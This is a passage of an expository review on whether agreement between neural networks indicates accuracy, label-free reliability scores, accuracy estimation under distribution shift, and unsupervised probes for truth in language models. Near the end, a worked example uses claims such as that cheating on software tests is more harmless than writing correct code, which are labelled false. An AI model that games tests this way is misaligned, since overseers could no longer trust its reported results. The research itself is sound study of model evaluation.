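The models were most alike where they failed. If agreement came from accurate representation, they should have been most alike where they succeeded. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly, but they acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. For common sense, the difference in CKA between hard and easy problems was only 0.007.

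These CKA values are raw scores, and each of the two difficulty groups has just over 200 problems. With so few inputs, random noise in layers of 2,000 units would give a CKA of about 0.91. Real activations have a lower chance level, but nobody knows how much lower it is for each group, so a difference of 0.067 is hard to interpret by itself. The neighbour scores support the difference (0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones), and their chance level is only about 0.02.

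Agreement also depended on the stage of processing. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, so the models processed the problems similarly at first but were much less alike when they produced their answers. Usama and Chang conclude that convergence may reflect "shared failure modes rather than shared truth".

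### When agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence of accuracy than one model's output alone, provided that neither output was derived from the other or both from the same source. A small calculation shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose two networks answer questions such as "Is this animal more like a wolf or a husky?" and each is right 80 percent of the time, judged by some outside standard. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94 percent of the time. But if they share all their errors, they always agree and are still right only 80 percent of the time.

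Real models probably fall in between. Suppose that all the networks repeat an answer from a common source on half the questions and err independently on the other half. The common source is also right 80 percent of the time. Two networks then agree on the right answer for 72 percent of questions (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 64) and on the wrong one for 12 percent (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4). The table gives the chance that a unanimous answer is right.

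| | Two networks | Three networks | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 94% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| Common source for half the questions | 86% | 86% | 82% |
| All errors shared | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When networks take their answers to half the questions from a common source, agreement among ten networks is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between two. Ten networks answering independently would all agree only about 11 percent of the time, so a unanimous answer most likely came from the common source.

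The networks also have to be better than chance. If each is right only 40 percent of the time and their errors are independent, an answer that two of them agree on is right 31 percent of the time. To judge how likely a shared answer is to be right, we therefore need to know roughly how accurate the networks are and how often they make the same mistakes. Measuring either requires ground truth for at least some questions.

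Large language models can be expected to share errors because they learn from much of the same text, use similar designs and train on the same task of predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want models to resemble people, and that a design succeeds partly because it suits the available computer chips. Ramidi and Scharp warn that standard training methods may themselves impose a common structure on different data. Because of these similarities, agreement among models is not independent evidence that they are accurate.

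Agreement between an image model and a language model is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between two language models, because their training data have less in common. A mistake in an encyclopedia can't directly affect a model trained only on photographs. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. If both photographers and writers associate wolves with snow, both kinds of model could share that error.

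For whole maps, we can split the distances in each network into three parts that don't correlate with one another: the true distances, an error that all the networks share, and an error private to each network. If their variances are T, S and P, then

correlation between two networks = (T + S) / (T + S + P)

correlation of one network with the truth = √( T / (T + S + P) )

| | T | S | P | Between networks | With the truth |
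|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Private errors disappear | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Private errors disappear and shared errors double | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Convergence accompanies higher accuracy in one case and lower accuracy in the other. The shared error, like the constant 3 kg error of the faulty bathroom scale, lowers accuracy without lowering repeatability.

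Bangachev and colleagues provide evidence that private errors shrink with more data. They compared how language models and text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) represent common English words, and found that the models agreed more on more frequent words. The noise seemed to fall with the square root of a word's frequency, as statistical errors usually do, so four times as many occurrences would halve it. This is a good explanation of why models with more data agree more, and it doesn't assume that they have discovered anything beyond what is in the data. A false belief that is common in the text would also become clearer with more examples.

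Measuring the error that models share requires comparing them with an outside standard. Huh and colleagues did this for colour. They calculated one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in CIFAR-10 images and took others from language models. All of them roughly resembled CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. This is more direct evidence of accuracy than agreement between the models, but only for colour.

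They also report that language models which agree more with an image model are better at choosing sensible continuations of a text and solving mathematical word problems. But larger models tend to do better and agree more, so size could account for both. Here too, the researchers used correct answers to measure success. If such checks showed that agreement went with accuracy in many different domains, it would be reasonable to put some trust in agreement elsewhere, at least where the models learn from similar data.

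### What the models agree about

Calling something a shared error assumes we know what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores can't determine this, using what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs and for horses in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. If two models have the same state, they agree in either case, so comparing them doesn't tell us whether they share an error.

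Landau and Keren, like Millikan and Shea, explain what a state represents by its function. On this view, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs. Shea holds that even a system that arose by chance could acquire content by interacting with its surroundings and learning from success and failure. Landau and Keren think learning could also give functions to a language model's states.

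They recommend studying what role a state plays in a particular task, and which later parts of the model use it, before drawing conclusions from similar activations. They also see the findings of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of their worry, since larger models offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. The connection is fairly loose, because null calibration only removes agreement due to chance. Even if two models agreed perfectly for other reasons, we would still have to decide whether a state represents only dogs or also horses in poor light.

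Landau and Keren would accept a more modest hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. Huh and colleagues might accept it too, since they suggest in a footnote that the pattern of observations could itself be the "platonic reality". On that reading, a network that represents wolves as close to snow may be accurate about a collection of photographs, and its agreement with other networks could be good evidence of that accuracy. But anyone using the network to recognise a wolf on grass would still have to find out whether the photographs were typical of wolves.

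## Reliability scores computed without labels, tested against labelled tasks

Engineers often take a network that someone else has trained on a large general dataset and reuse its representations for their own task, called a downstream task, such as telling wolves from huskies. They leave the network's weights unchanged and train a small model, the head, on its activation vectors. If labels for the task are scarce, it would help to know beforehand whether the vectors are good enough, and several groups have proposed scores that need only unlabelled inputs. Unlike agreement between large models, these scores have an agreed target, accuracy on the downstream task, so researchers can calculate a score first and then use labels to test how well it predicted that accuracy.

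### Counting the neighbours that stay

Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, score one input at a time. They start with several pre-trained networks and a set of downstream tasks. For each network and task they assume the best possible head, so that nobody can blame the representation for a badly trained one. The reliability of an input x is then its average performance over the tasks:

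reliability(x) = (1 / number of tasks) × Σ over tasks t of performance_t(predictions for x, correct answer for x)

One measure of performance is the negative Brier score, which requires labels to compute. Suppose the networks' heads give a photograph an average probability of 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky". If the photograph shows a wolf, the Brier score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it shows a husky, the score is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, which is much worse.

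Under this definition, an activation vector is reliable if heads can get correct answers from it, although the vector itself is neither true nor false. Its reliability therefore depends on the tasks. The vector for a photograph of a wolf in snow might work perfectly for "animal or vehicle" and badly for "wolf or husky", so two engineers using different tasks could correctly assign it different reliabilities.

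To estimate reliability without labels, one might check whether the networks give the input similar vectors. Park and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. One network's space may be a rotated copy of another's, in which case the vectors differ greatly but suitable heads make identical predictions. They compare neighbours instead. They choose a set of reference pictures and find the k that lie nearest to the input in each network. With M networks, the neighbourhood consistency of x is

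NC_k(x) = (1 / M²) × Σ over pairs of networks of (pictures in both lists / pictures in either list)

For example, suppose three networks give these lists of five neighbours for one photograph:

| Network | Five nearest reference pictures |
|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D, E |
| Second | A, B, C, D, F |
| Third | A, B, G, H, I |

The first two lists have four pictures in common out of six, which gives 0.67. The third list has two pictures in common with each of the others, out of eight, which gives 0.25 twice. The total is 1.17, and dividing by 3² gives 0.13. If all three lists were the same, the score would be 3/9, or 0.33, the highest possible with three networks. (With ten networks the maximum is 0.45, so scores from different numbers of networks aren't comparable.)

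The formula contains no labels and no tasks. Its justification is a theorem about a reference picture that stays close to the input in every network. Let ε be the greatest distance between the two, let L be the most that a head's output can change per unit of distance, and let σ be the standard deviation of the networks' predictions for the reference picture. Then

standard deviation of the predictions for x ≤ √2 × L × ε + σ

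If L is 1, ε is 0.1 and σ is 0.05, the predictions for x have a standard deviation of at most 0.19. The theorem limits how far the predictions can differ, but they can all be wrong. Park and colleagues describe a photograph of a fox that one network places near a dog and another places near a cat, and their method rightly gives it a low score. If every network placed the fox among the same dogs, it would get the highest possible score, though the heads would probably all predict "dog".

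### Results for single photographs

To test the score, Park and colleagues trained networks without labels by three methods, using ten random seeds for each. They used 5,000 reference images and set k to 100. Then they used labels to train heads on pairs of categories, such as cats and dogs, and measured how well the heads performed on each image.

They compared the two rankings of photographs using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of photographs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the range of τ across training methods, network sizes and collections, with performance measured by the Brier score. "New collections" means that the heads classified pictures from a collection not used for pre-training.

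| Score | Same collection | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.17 to 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Length of the activation vector | 0.02 to 0.33 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| Closeness to the nearest reference picture | −0.16 to 0.34 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Similarity of the vectors across networks | −0.19 to 0.11 | −0.18 to 0.02 |

Neighbourhood consistency was the only score that never correlated negatively with performance on the labelled tasks, which is an advantage for someone who has no labels to check it with. A τ of 0.37 means the score ranks about 68 percent of pairs correctly, if there are no ties, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On new collections, it ranked between 51 and 58 percent correctly. In 7 of the 18 comparisons on those collections, vector length did better, and it requires only one network and no reference pictures.

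Park and colleagues also measured performance by the confidence of the heads' average prediction, a measure that doesn't use the photograph's correct answer. Neighbourhood consistency correlated more strongly with confidence than with the Brier score in all 30 comparisons. Part of the difference may be luck, since a single prediction can be right or wrong by chance. But one would also expect a difference from a theorem about how much predictions vary.

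Few engineers have ten versions of a network, so the researchers also made nine slightly altered copies of a single one by adding random noise to its weights. Because too little noise leaves every neighbour in place and too much makes the neighbours random, they chose the amount at which the scores differed most between pictures, which again requires no labels. For pictures from the same collection, τ was between 0.12 and 0.32, so this single-network version lost only part of the signal.

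### Scores for whole networks

An engineer choosing between hundreds of public networks needs a score for each network rather than each photograph. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tests such scores on 260 vision models and six image collections, and sorts the scores into three families.

Spectral scores such as NE-Sum and RankMe measure how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the directions of its activation space. NE-Sum divides the total variance by the largest variance in any one direction. If the variances in four directions are 4, 2, 1 and 1, NE-Sum is 8/4 = 2, and if all four are equal, it is 4. RankMe also counts roughly how many directions the layer uses.

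Relational scores depend on the pairwise similarity of the inputs' vectors. Self-Cluster is 0 when the vectors point evenly in all directions and 1 when they all coincide.

The third family has one member, intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its neighbours. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1 even though the wire hangs in a three-dimensional room. To estimate it, one divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest, calls the ratio μ, and calculates

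intrinsic dimension = number of points / Σ log μ

The median of these ratios is 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions, where there is much more room just beyond the nearest neighbour.

The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's vectors and compared its accuracy with the scores. The table gives rank correlations, so −1 would mean that networks with lower scores were always more accurate. The column for RankMe within one architecture shows the lowest and highest correlations among four architecture types.

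| Images | Intrinsic dimension, all models | RankMe, all models | RankMe, within one architecture | Self-Cluster, self-supervised models | Self-Cluster, supervised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 to 0.90 | −0.81 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.75 | −0.73 | −0.11 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.63 to 0.87 | −0.91 | −0.12 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.36 to 0.70 | −0.89 | −0.02 |
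| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.65 to 0.94 | −0.63 | −0.15 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.55 to 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.09 |

Intrinsic dimension tracked accuracy most consistently. Networks with a lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate on all six collections, although the relation was weak for scenes and satellite images. Most of the networks had been trained on data that included ImageNet, so the result for that collection deserves less weight. The score was also unreliable within some groups of networks. Among the 64 ResNets, an older and very common design, it had no significant correlation with accuracy on four of the six collections.

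RankMe looks mediocre across all models but excellent within one architecture. This can happen when two architectures have different typical scores. Suppose three networks of one design score 100, 200 and 300 and are 70, 75 and 80 percent accurate, while three of another design score 500, 600 and 700 and are 58, 63 and 68 percent accurate. Accuracy rises with the score within each design, but the network with the highest score overall is less accurate than every network of the first design.

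Layer width, which an engineer can read from the network's description, may also explain RankMe's success within an architecture. Wider layers have more directions to count, and the wider versions of a design are usually larger and more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of units, it had a significant positive correlation with accuracy in only 1 of 24 combinations of architecture and collection, and a significant negative one in 8.

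Self-Cluster was a strong guide for self-supervised models on five of the six collections but no use for supervised ones. A low Self-Cluster score may be a sign that self-supervised training worked, because many self-supervised methods are designed to spread the vectors out. Otherwise, a network could meet the training objective by giving every picture the same vector. Supervised training is not designed to spread the vectors out. The self-supervised group was small, though, with 32 networks against 209 supervised ones.

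The labelled test can also mislead. The condition number, which compares a layer's most and least active directions, correlated with a linear classifier's accuracy at 0.33 on CIFAR-100 and 0.37 on Places-365. When the researchers replaced the linear classifier with one that copies the label of the nearest training image, both correlations fell to 0.04. The condition number affects the arithmetic used to fit a linear classifier, so it had mostly predicted how well the fitting would work.

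### Skin photographs from two collections

A label-free score can fail even when the vectors contain the information it is supposed to detect. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) examined networks that classify skin lesions. The networks were trained on images from two collections, ISIC with diagnoses and PAD-UFES without them, and training pushed them to make the two collections hard to tell apart. Hospitals might want this so that a network relies on the lesion rather than the camera.

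Tran compared 13 such networks, which differed in random seed and in the strength of a penalty meant to separate information about the lesion from information about its context. As the penalty rose from 0 to 1 to 5, the average condition number within diagnostic classes rose from about 76 to 560 to 5,330. Four other measures of the vectors' geometry showed no clear trend.

Tran then calculated eight scores that engineers use to flag unfamiliar inputs, five based on distances and three on other principles. He measured each by the chance that a random PAD-UFES image would look more unfamiliar than a random ISIC test image, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the networks, the results for the eight scores were between 0.39 and 0.45, and seven showed no consistent change as the geometry changed. The result for the eighth, which is based on the classifier's confidence, rose from 0.43 to 0.51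 at the strongest penalty, but Tran treats this only as a possible lead because he had tested so many scores.

Probes trained on labels for the two collections did much better with the same vectors, telling the collections apart with a score of 0.72 to 0.81. So the training had left information about the source in the vectors, but in a form that the label-free scores mostly couldn't use.

For Mahalanobis distance, one of the eight scores, the lack of change is less surprising than Tran's discussion suggests. It measures each direction in units of that direction's variation, so stretching an axis raises the condition number but leaves the distance the same, provided one recalculates the variation afterwards. The other distance-based scores don't have this property, and they didn't change much either.

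A value below 0.5, such as 0.40, means that images from the second collection tended to look more familiar than those from the first. Reversing the score would give 0.60, which is better than guessing, but an engineer would have to know which collection each image came from to discover that the score needed reversing.

The audit covers a narrow case. Training had tried to make the second collection indistinguishable from the first, so the scores might do better with images from elsewhere. The audit also defines reliability only as the ability to detect the second collection, which differs from diagnostic accuracy because a network may diagnose an unfamiliar-looking lesion correctly and a familiar-looking one wrongly.

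### Estimating accuracy from agreement between outputs

Once a network has a head for a particular task, engineers can compare outputs instead of activations. This gives results as percentages of correct answers, which are more useful than a ranking.

Two networks that each have an error rate of 10 percent could disagree on anything from 0 to 20 percent of inputs, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks trained on separate data disagreed at a rate close to their error rate. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* extended the finding to networks that share their training data and differ only in their random seeds. The match is a little looser for these networks. In the paper's results, the error was mostly between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so a disagreement of 6 percent would suggest an error of 6 to 7.8 percent.

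A harder test used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. Networks learned from one kind of picture and then classified the others. For pre-trained networks, the estimate stayed roughly right except when going from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs. Identifying these exceptions required labels. Pre-trained networks often fitted the rule better than networks trained from scratch, although one might expect their common starting point to lead them to make the same mistakes.

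The method's proof requires the collection of networks to be well calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases. The guarantee may therefore fail on inputs with high disagreement, where an engineer most needs a warning.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) takes a different route for data from new conditions. For many networks and kinds of change, accuracy on the new data is close to a straight-line function of accuracy on the old. The paper reports that agreement between pairs of networks then follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. In a simplified example, three pairs of networks agree as follows:

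| | Old photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 90% | 75% |
| Second pair | 85% | 65% |
| Third pair | 80% | 55% |

These points lie on the line "new = 2 × old − 105". If a network gets 88 percent of the old photographs right, its estimated accuracy on the new ones is 2 × 88 − 105, or 71 percent. This estimate uses labels only for the old photographs.

An engineer can check without labels whether the agreement figures form a line, and should distrust the estimate if they don't. The evidence that accuracy follows the same line comes from earlier cases, and the paper explicitly does not claim that the pattern is universal. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) later adapted the method to large pre-trained models, and it still relies on the observed link between the agreement and accuracy lines.

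*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy on new data from the confidence of a single network. Suppose the network classifies 900 of 1,000 old photographs correctly. The method finds the confidence level, say 0.7, that the network exceeds on exactly 900 of the 1,000. If the network exceeds 0.7 on 740 of 1,000 new photographs, its estimated accuracy on them is 74 percent. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

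### The same photographs with two accuracies

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. Suppose we know everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. We can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions about the change determine how likely each label is for each new input. Estimating accuracy in general is as hard as learning the correct labels, because someone who could find the accuracy of any classifier could try one after another until they found the best.

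For example, the classifier that answers "wolf" whenever there is snow was originally tested on photographs of 120 wolves and 80 huskies in snow, and 20 wolves and 780 huskies without it. In a new set of 1,000 photographs, too blurred to show anything but the background, 800 show snow. At least two things could explain the increase from 200.

In the first case, winter has made snow more common, but each background keeps its mix of animals, as in the earlier example. In the second, wolves have become more common. Each kind of animal still appears in snow at the same rate as before, so 800 snowy photographs imply about 925 wolves.

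| | Wolves in snow | Huskies in snow | Wolves without snow | Huskies without snow | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter has come | 480 | 320 | 5 | 195 | 675 (67.5%) |
| Wolves are more common | 793 | 7 | 132 | 68 | 861 (86.1%) |

The photographs look the same in both cases, so the activations, neighbours and outputs are the same, and so is any score calculated from them. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 60 percent on photographs with snow and 97.5 percent on the rest, which matches its original accuracy on each group. Its average confidence on the new photographs is 67.5 percent. This equals its accuracy if winter has come, but is almost 19 points below its accuracy if wolves have multiplied.

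An engineer who knows which kind of change took place can solve the problem by reweighting the old labelled photographs, giving more weight to those with snow in the first case and to those with wolves in the second. Garg and colleagues prove, for a similar pair of cases, that a method that is right about one must be wrong about the other. Clearer photographs would help here by making the animals visible, but the theorem still applies to whatever the inputs don't determine.

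### What to calibrate a score on

Interpreting a label-free score as a level of accuracy requires labelled cases. An engineer could calculate neighbourhood consistency for 1,000 labelled photographs and find, say, that the heads get 95 percent right in the higher-scoring half and 75 percent in the lower. The heads should then be about as accurate on new photographs from the same source with similar scores.

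The record has to come from the same kind of network, trained with the same kind of objective. Evidence that a low Self-Cluster score is good in self-supervised models is no reason to assume the same for a supervised one. The record also has to come from a similar task, since intrinsic dimension was a good guide for flowers but a poor one for scenes. And it has to concern the same choice, because evidence that a score can rank 260 networks doesn't show that it can pick out the photographs that one network will get wrong.

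The hardest requirement is that the labelled cases include the kind of changed data the network will be used on. Some methods calibrate a score on several labelled datasets, each altered in a different way, and then apply it to a new dataset. Garg and colleagues found that this failed on a real-world change because the new data didn't follow the pattern of the earlier datasets.

Labelling a small sample from the new conditions is often more informative than improving the score. If a ranger who can identify the animals labels 200 randomly chosen new photographs, the measured accuracy will usually fall between 61 and 74 percent if winter has come, and between 81 and 91 percent if wolves have multiplied. These ranges don't overlap, so 200 labels are enough to distinguish two cases that no amount of unlabelled data could separate.

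## Experiments on finding truth inside a language model without labels

Statements, unlike photographs, are logically related to one another. If "cats are mammals" is true, then "cats are not mammals" is false, and we can know this without knowing anything about cats. Several groups have tried to use these relations instead of labels to find out which statements a language model internally treats as true. This would help most where people can't check a model's answers, or where the model has learned to repeat common mistakes.

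### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the language model on both texts and record the activation vector at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two vectors comes from one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.

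A linear probe then converts each vector into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the number for "Yes" and p⁻ the number for "No", training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1, and the second rewards confidence, since one of the two answers should be clearly false. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Both terms are needed because a probe could reach zero loss on the first alone by giving 0.5 to every text, or on the second alone by giving 0 to every text. The probe's answer comes from averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in this example and so "yes".

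Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six older models. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7 percent. In UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The misleading questions barely affected most of the other models' outputs, so the experiment on those models didn't really test whether CCS can find the truth when outputs are false.

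The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels. This hardly inflates the results, because the better of two readings of a random guesser would average only about 52 percent on 400 questions. A few labels would also be enough to choose a reading. For a probe that is 71 percent accurate, choosing the reading that gets most of eleven labelled questions right would pick the correct one about 93 percent of the time. The paper also describes a way to avoid labels in principle. A sentence that joins a true claim to a false one with "and" is false, so whichever side it falls on should mean "no".

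### Other properties that reach zero loss

Choosing between "yes" and "no" is a minor problem if the probe has found truth, but consistency doesn't guarantee that it has. Suppose one probe tracks truth, a second tracks it in reverse, and a third tracks whether the question mentions an animal. Each cell gives p⁺ and p⁻.

| Question | Truth | Truth reversed | Mentions an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
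| Are spiders insects? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is iron a metal? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

For every pair, the two numbers add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so all three probes have a perfect score. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same holds for any yes-or-no property of the questions. Imperfect probes have the same problem. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 changes the answer from "yes" to "no" but leaves the loss at 0.05, and we could do this for any questions we like. A second theorem gives a similar result for a slightly corrected version of the loss.

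Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs don't show that a linear probe can compute every such property or that training would find it. The animal probe has to give a high number to "Yes" for animal questions and to "No" for all others. As with the colour of an Othello disc, a weighted sum can do this only if the model's activations already contain the combination of the question's topic and the answer. This requirement might seem to rule out most irrelevant properties.

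The experiments show that the consistency condition in contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't rule out enough features other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and used CCS to classify each review as positive or negative. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and for many random seeds CCS separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

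In the next experiment, the prompts described a character called Alice as an expert on reviews and added, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. CCS mostly found Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Her opinions are perfectly consistent, because if she thinks a review is positive she doesn't think it is negative. (The researchers note that the probe may simply have detected whether the final word matched the one after "Alice thinks it is".)

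In a third version, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified. Instead, it contained examples in which she classified texts by topic, always correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the answer Alice would have given, and the rest mostly gave the correct one. Comparing seeds would therefore have revealed a problem, but not which group was right. It would have helped less in the previous experiment, where the results no longer split into two groups and high repeatability went with a wrong answer.

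Probes trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. CCS had found whichever yes-or-no property was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired vectors vary most and ignores consistency. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that the consistency term contributes little, and that CCS does well when truth is prominent.

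Adding more logical rules may not help, because a person's beliefs can obey the same rules as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent what many different people believe, since this helps to predict what those people write. Burns suggested in 2022 that there may be only a few consistent sets of beliefs in a model, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, one for each political group, culture or superstition that appears in the training text. Even with a short list, researchers would need something other than consistency to choose from it.

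### Statements with "not"

Labels don't necessarily solve this problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined CCS and a method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains probes on statements labelled true or false. They rebuilt the second method for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights, training probes on statements about several subjects and testing them on statements about another. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

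| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, and would score about 18 percent. The probes did better than that but worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in slightly different ones.

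Herrmann and Levinstein report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that CCS also fails when they rephrase sentences with negations. CCS is trained on pairs that end in "Yes" and "No", and consistency across those pairs doesn't guarantee consistency between a sentence and its negation. Detecting such a failure doesn't require labels. If a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "The earth orbits the sun" and 0.8 to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", at least one of those probabilities is badly wrong, whichever sentence is true.

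### When an internal state counts as a belief

A language model's beliefs can be false. A perfect probe for those beliefs will then give some wrong answers, and scoring the probe against the facts will count them as errors. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing a model's actual knowledge, as opposed to what people think that knowledge is.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has states that meet all four.

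| Standard | What it requires | Can we check it without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What we read from the state is mostly correct where the model should know the answer | No |
| Coherence | The readings obey logic and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence | Yes |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for different subjects | Partly |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to output | Partly |

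Coherence can be checked without knowing the answers, because logical relations between claims hold whether or not the claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd, so the probabilities of the two claims should add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that coherence is too weak on its own. A representation of what most Westerners believe, or of what is true in some imaginary world, could also be coherent.

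To test for uniformity, we could compare, without labels, the directions that a method finds for statements about cities and for statements about plants. But to say that the same direction works for both subjects, we need to know that it separates true statements from false ones in each. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against strong uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the best direction for ordinary statements about cities differed from the best direction for negated ones.

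To test whether a model uses a representation, we have to change its internal state and observe the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If we shift its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" toward false and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. We can detect that the answer changed without ground truth, but we can't tell that it got worse unless we know which answer is better.

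Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness, so that a belief would only have to fit the model's evidence. They decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable ones do. The second reason resembles Kornblith's argument about ravens and plovers. Because they kept accuracy, their account of belief still needs ground truth, but only for some well-settled questions. If a state is accurate on those and also uniform, researchers can use it to read the model's beliefs on unsettled questions.

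### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much better results with a different kind of coherence. Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to apply what it has learned to a task without giving it any labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. If y_i is the label for example x_i, the score for a whole set is

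U = α × Σ log P(y_i given x_i and all the other labelled examples) − number of logical inconsistencies

where P is the language model's probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is called mutual predictability. The logical rules are very simple, for instance that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

The paper illustrates this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The table adds invented probabilities and uses α = 50, the researchers' starting value.

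| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the rest | Mutual predictability | Inconsistencies | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
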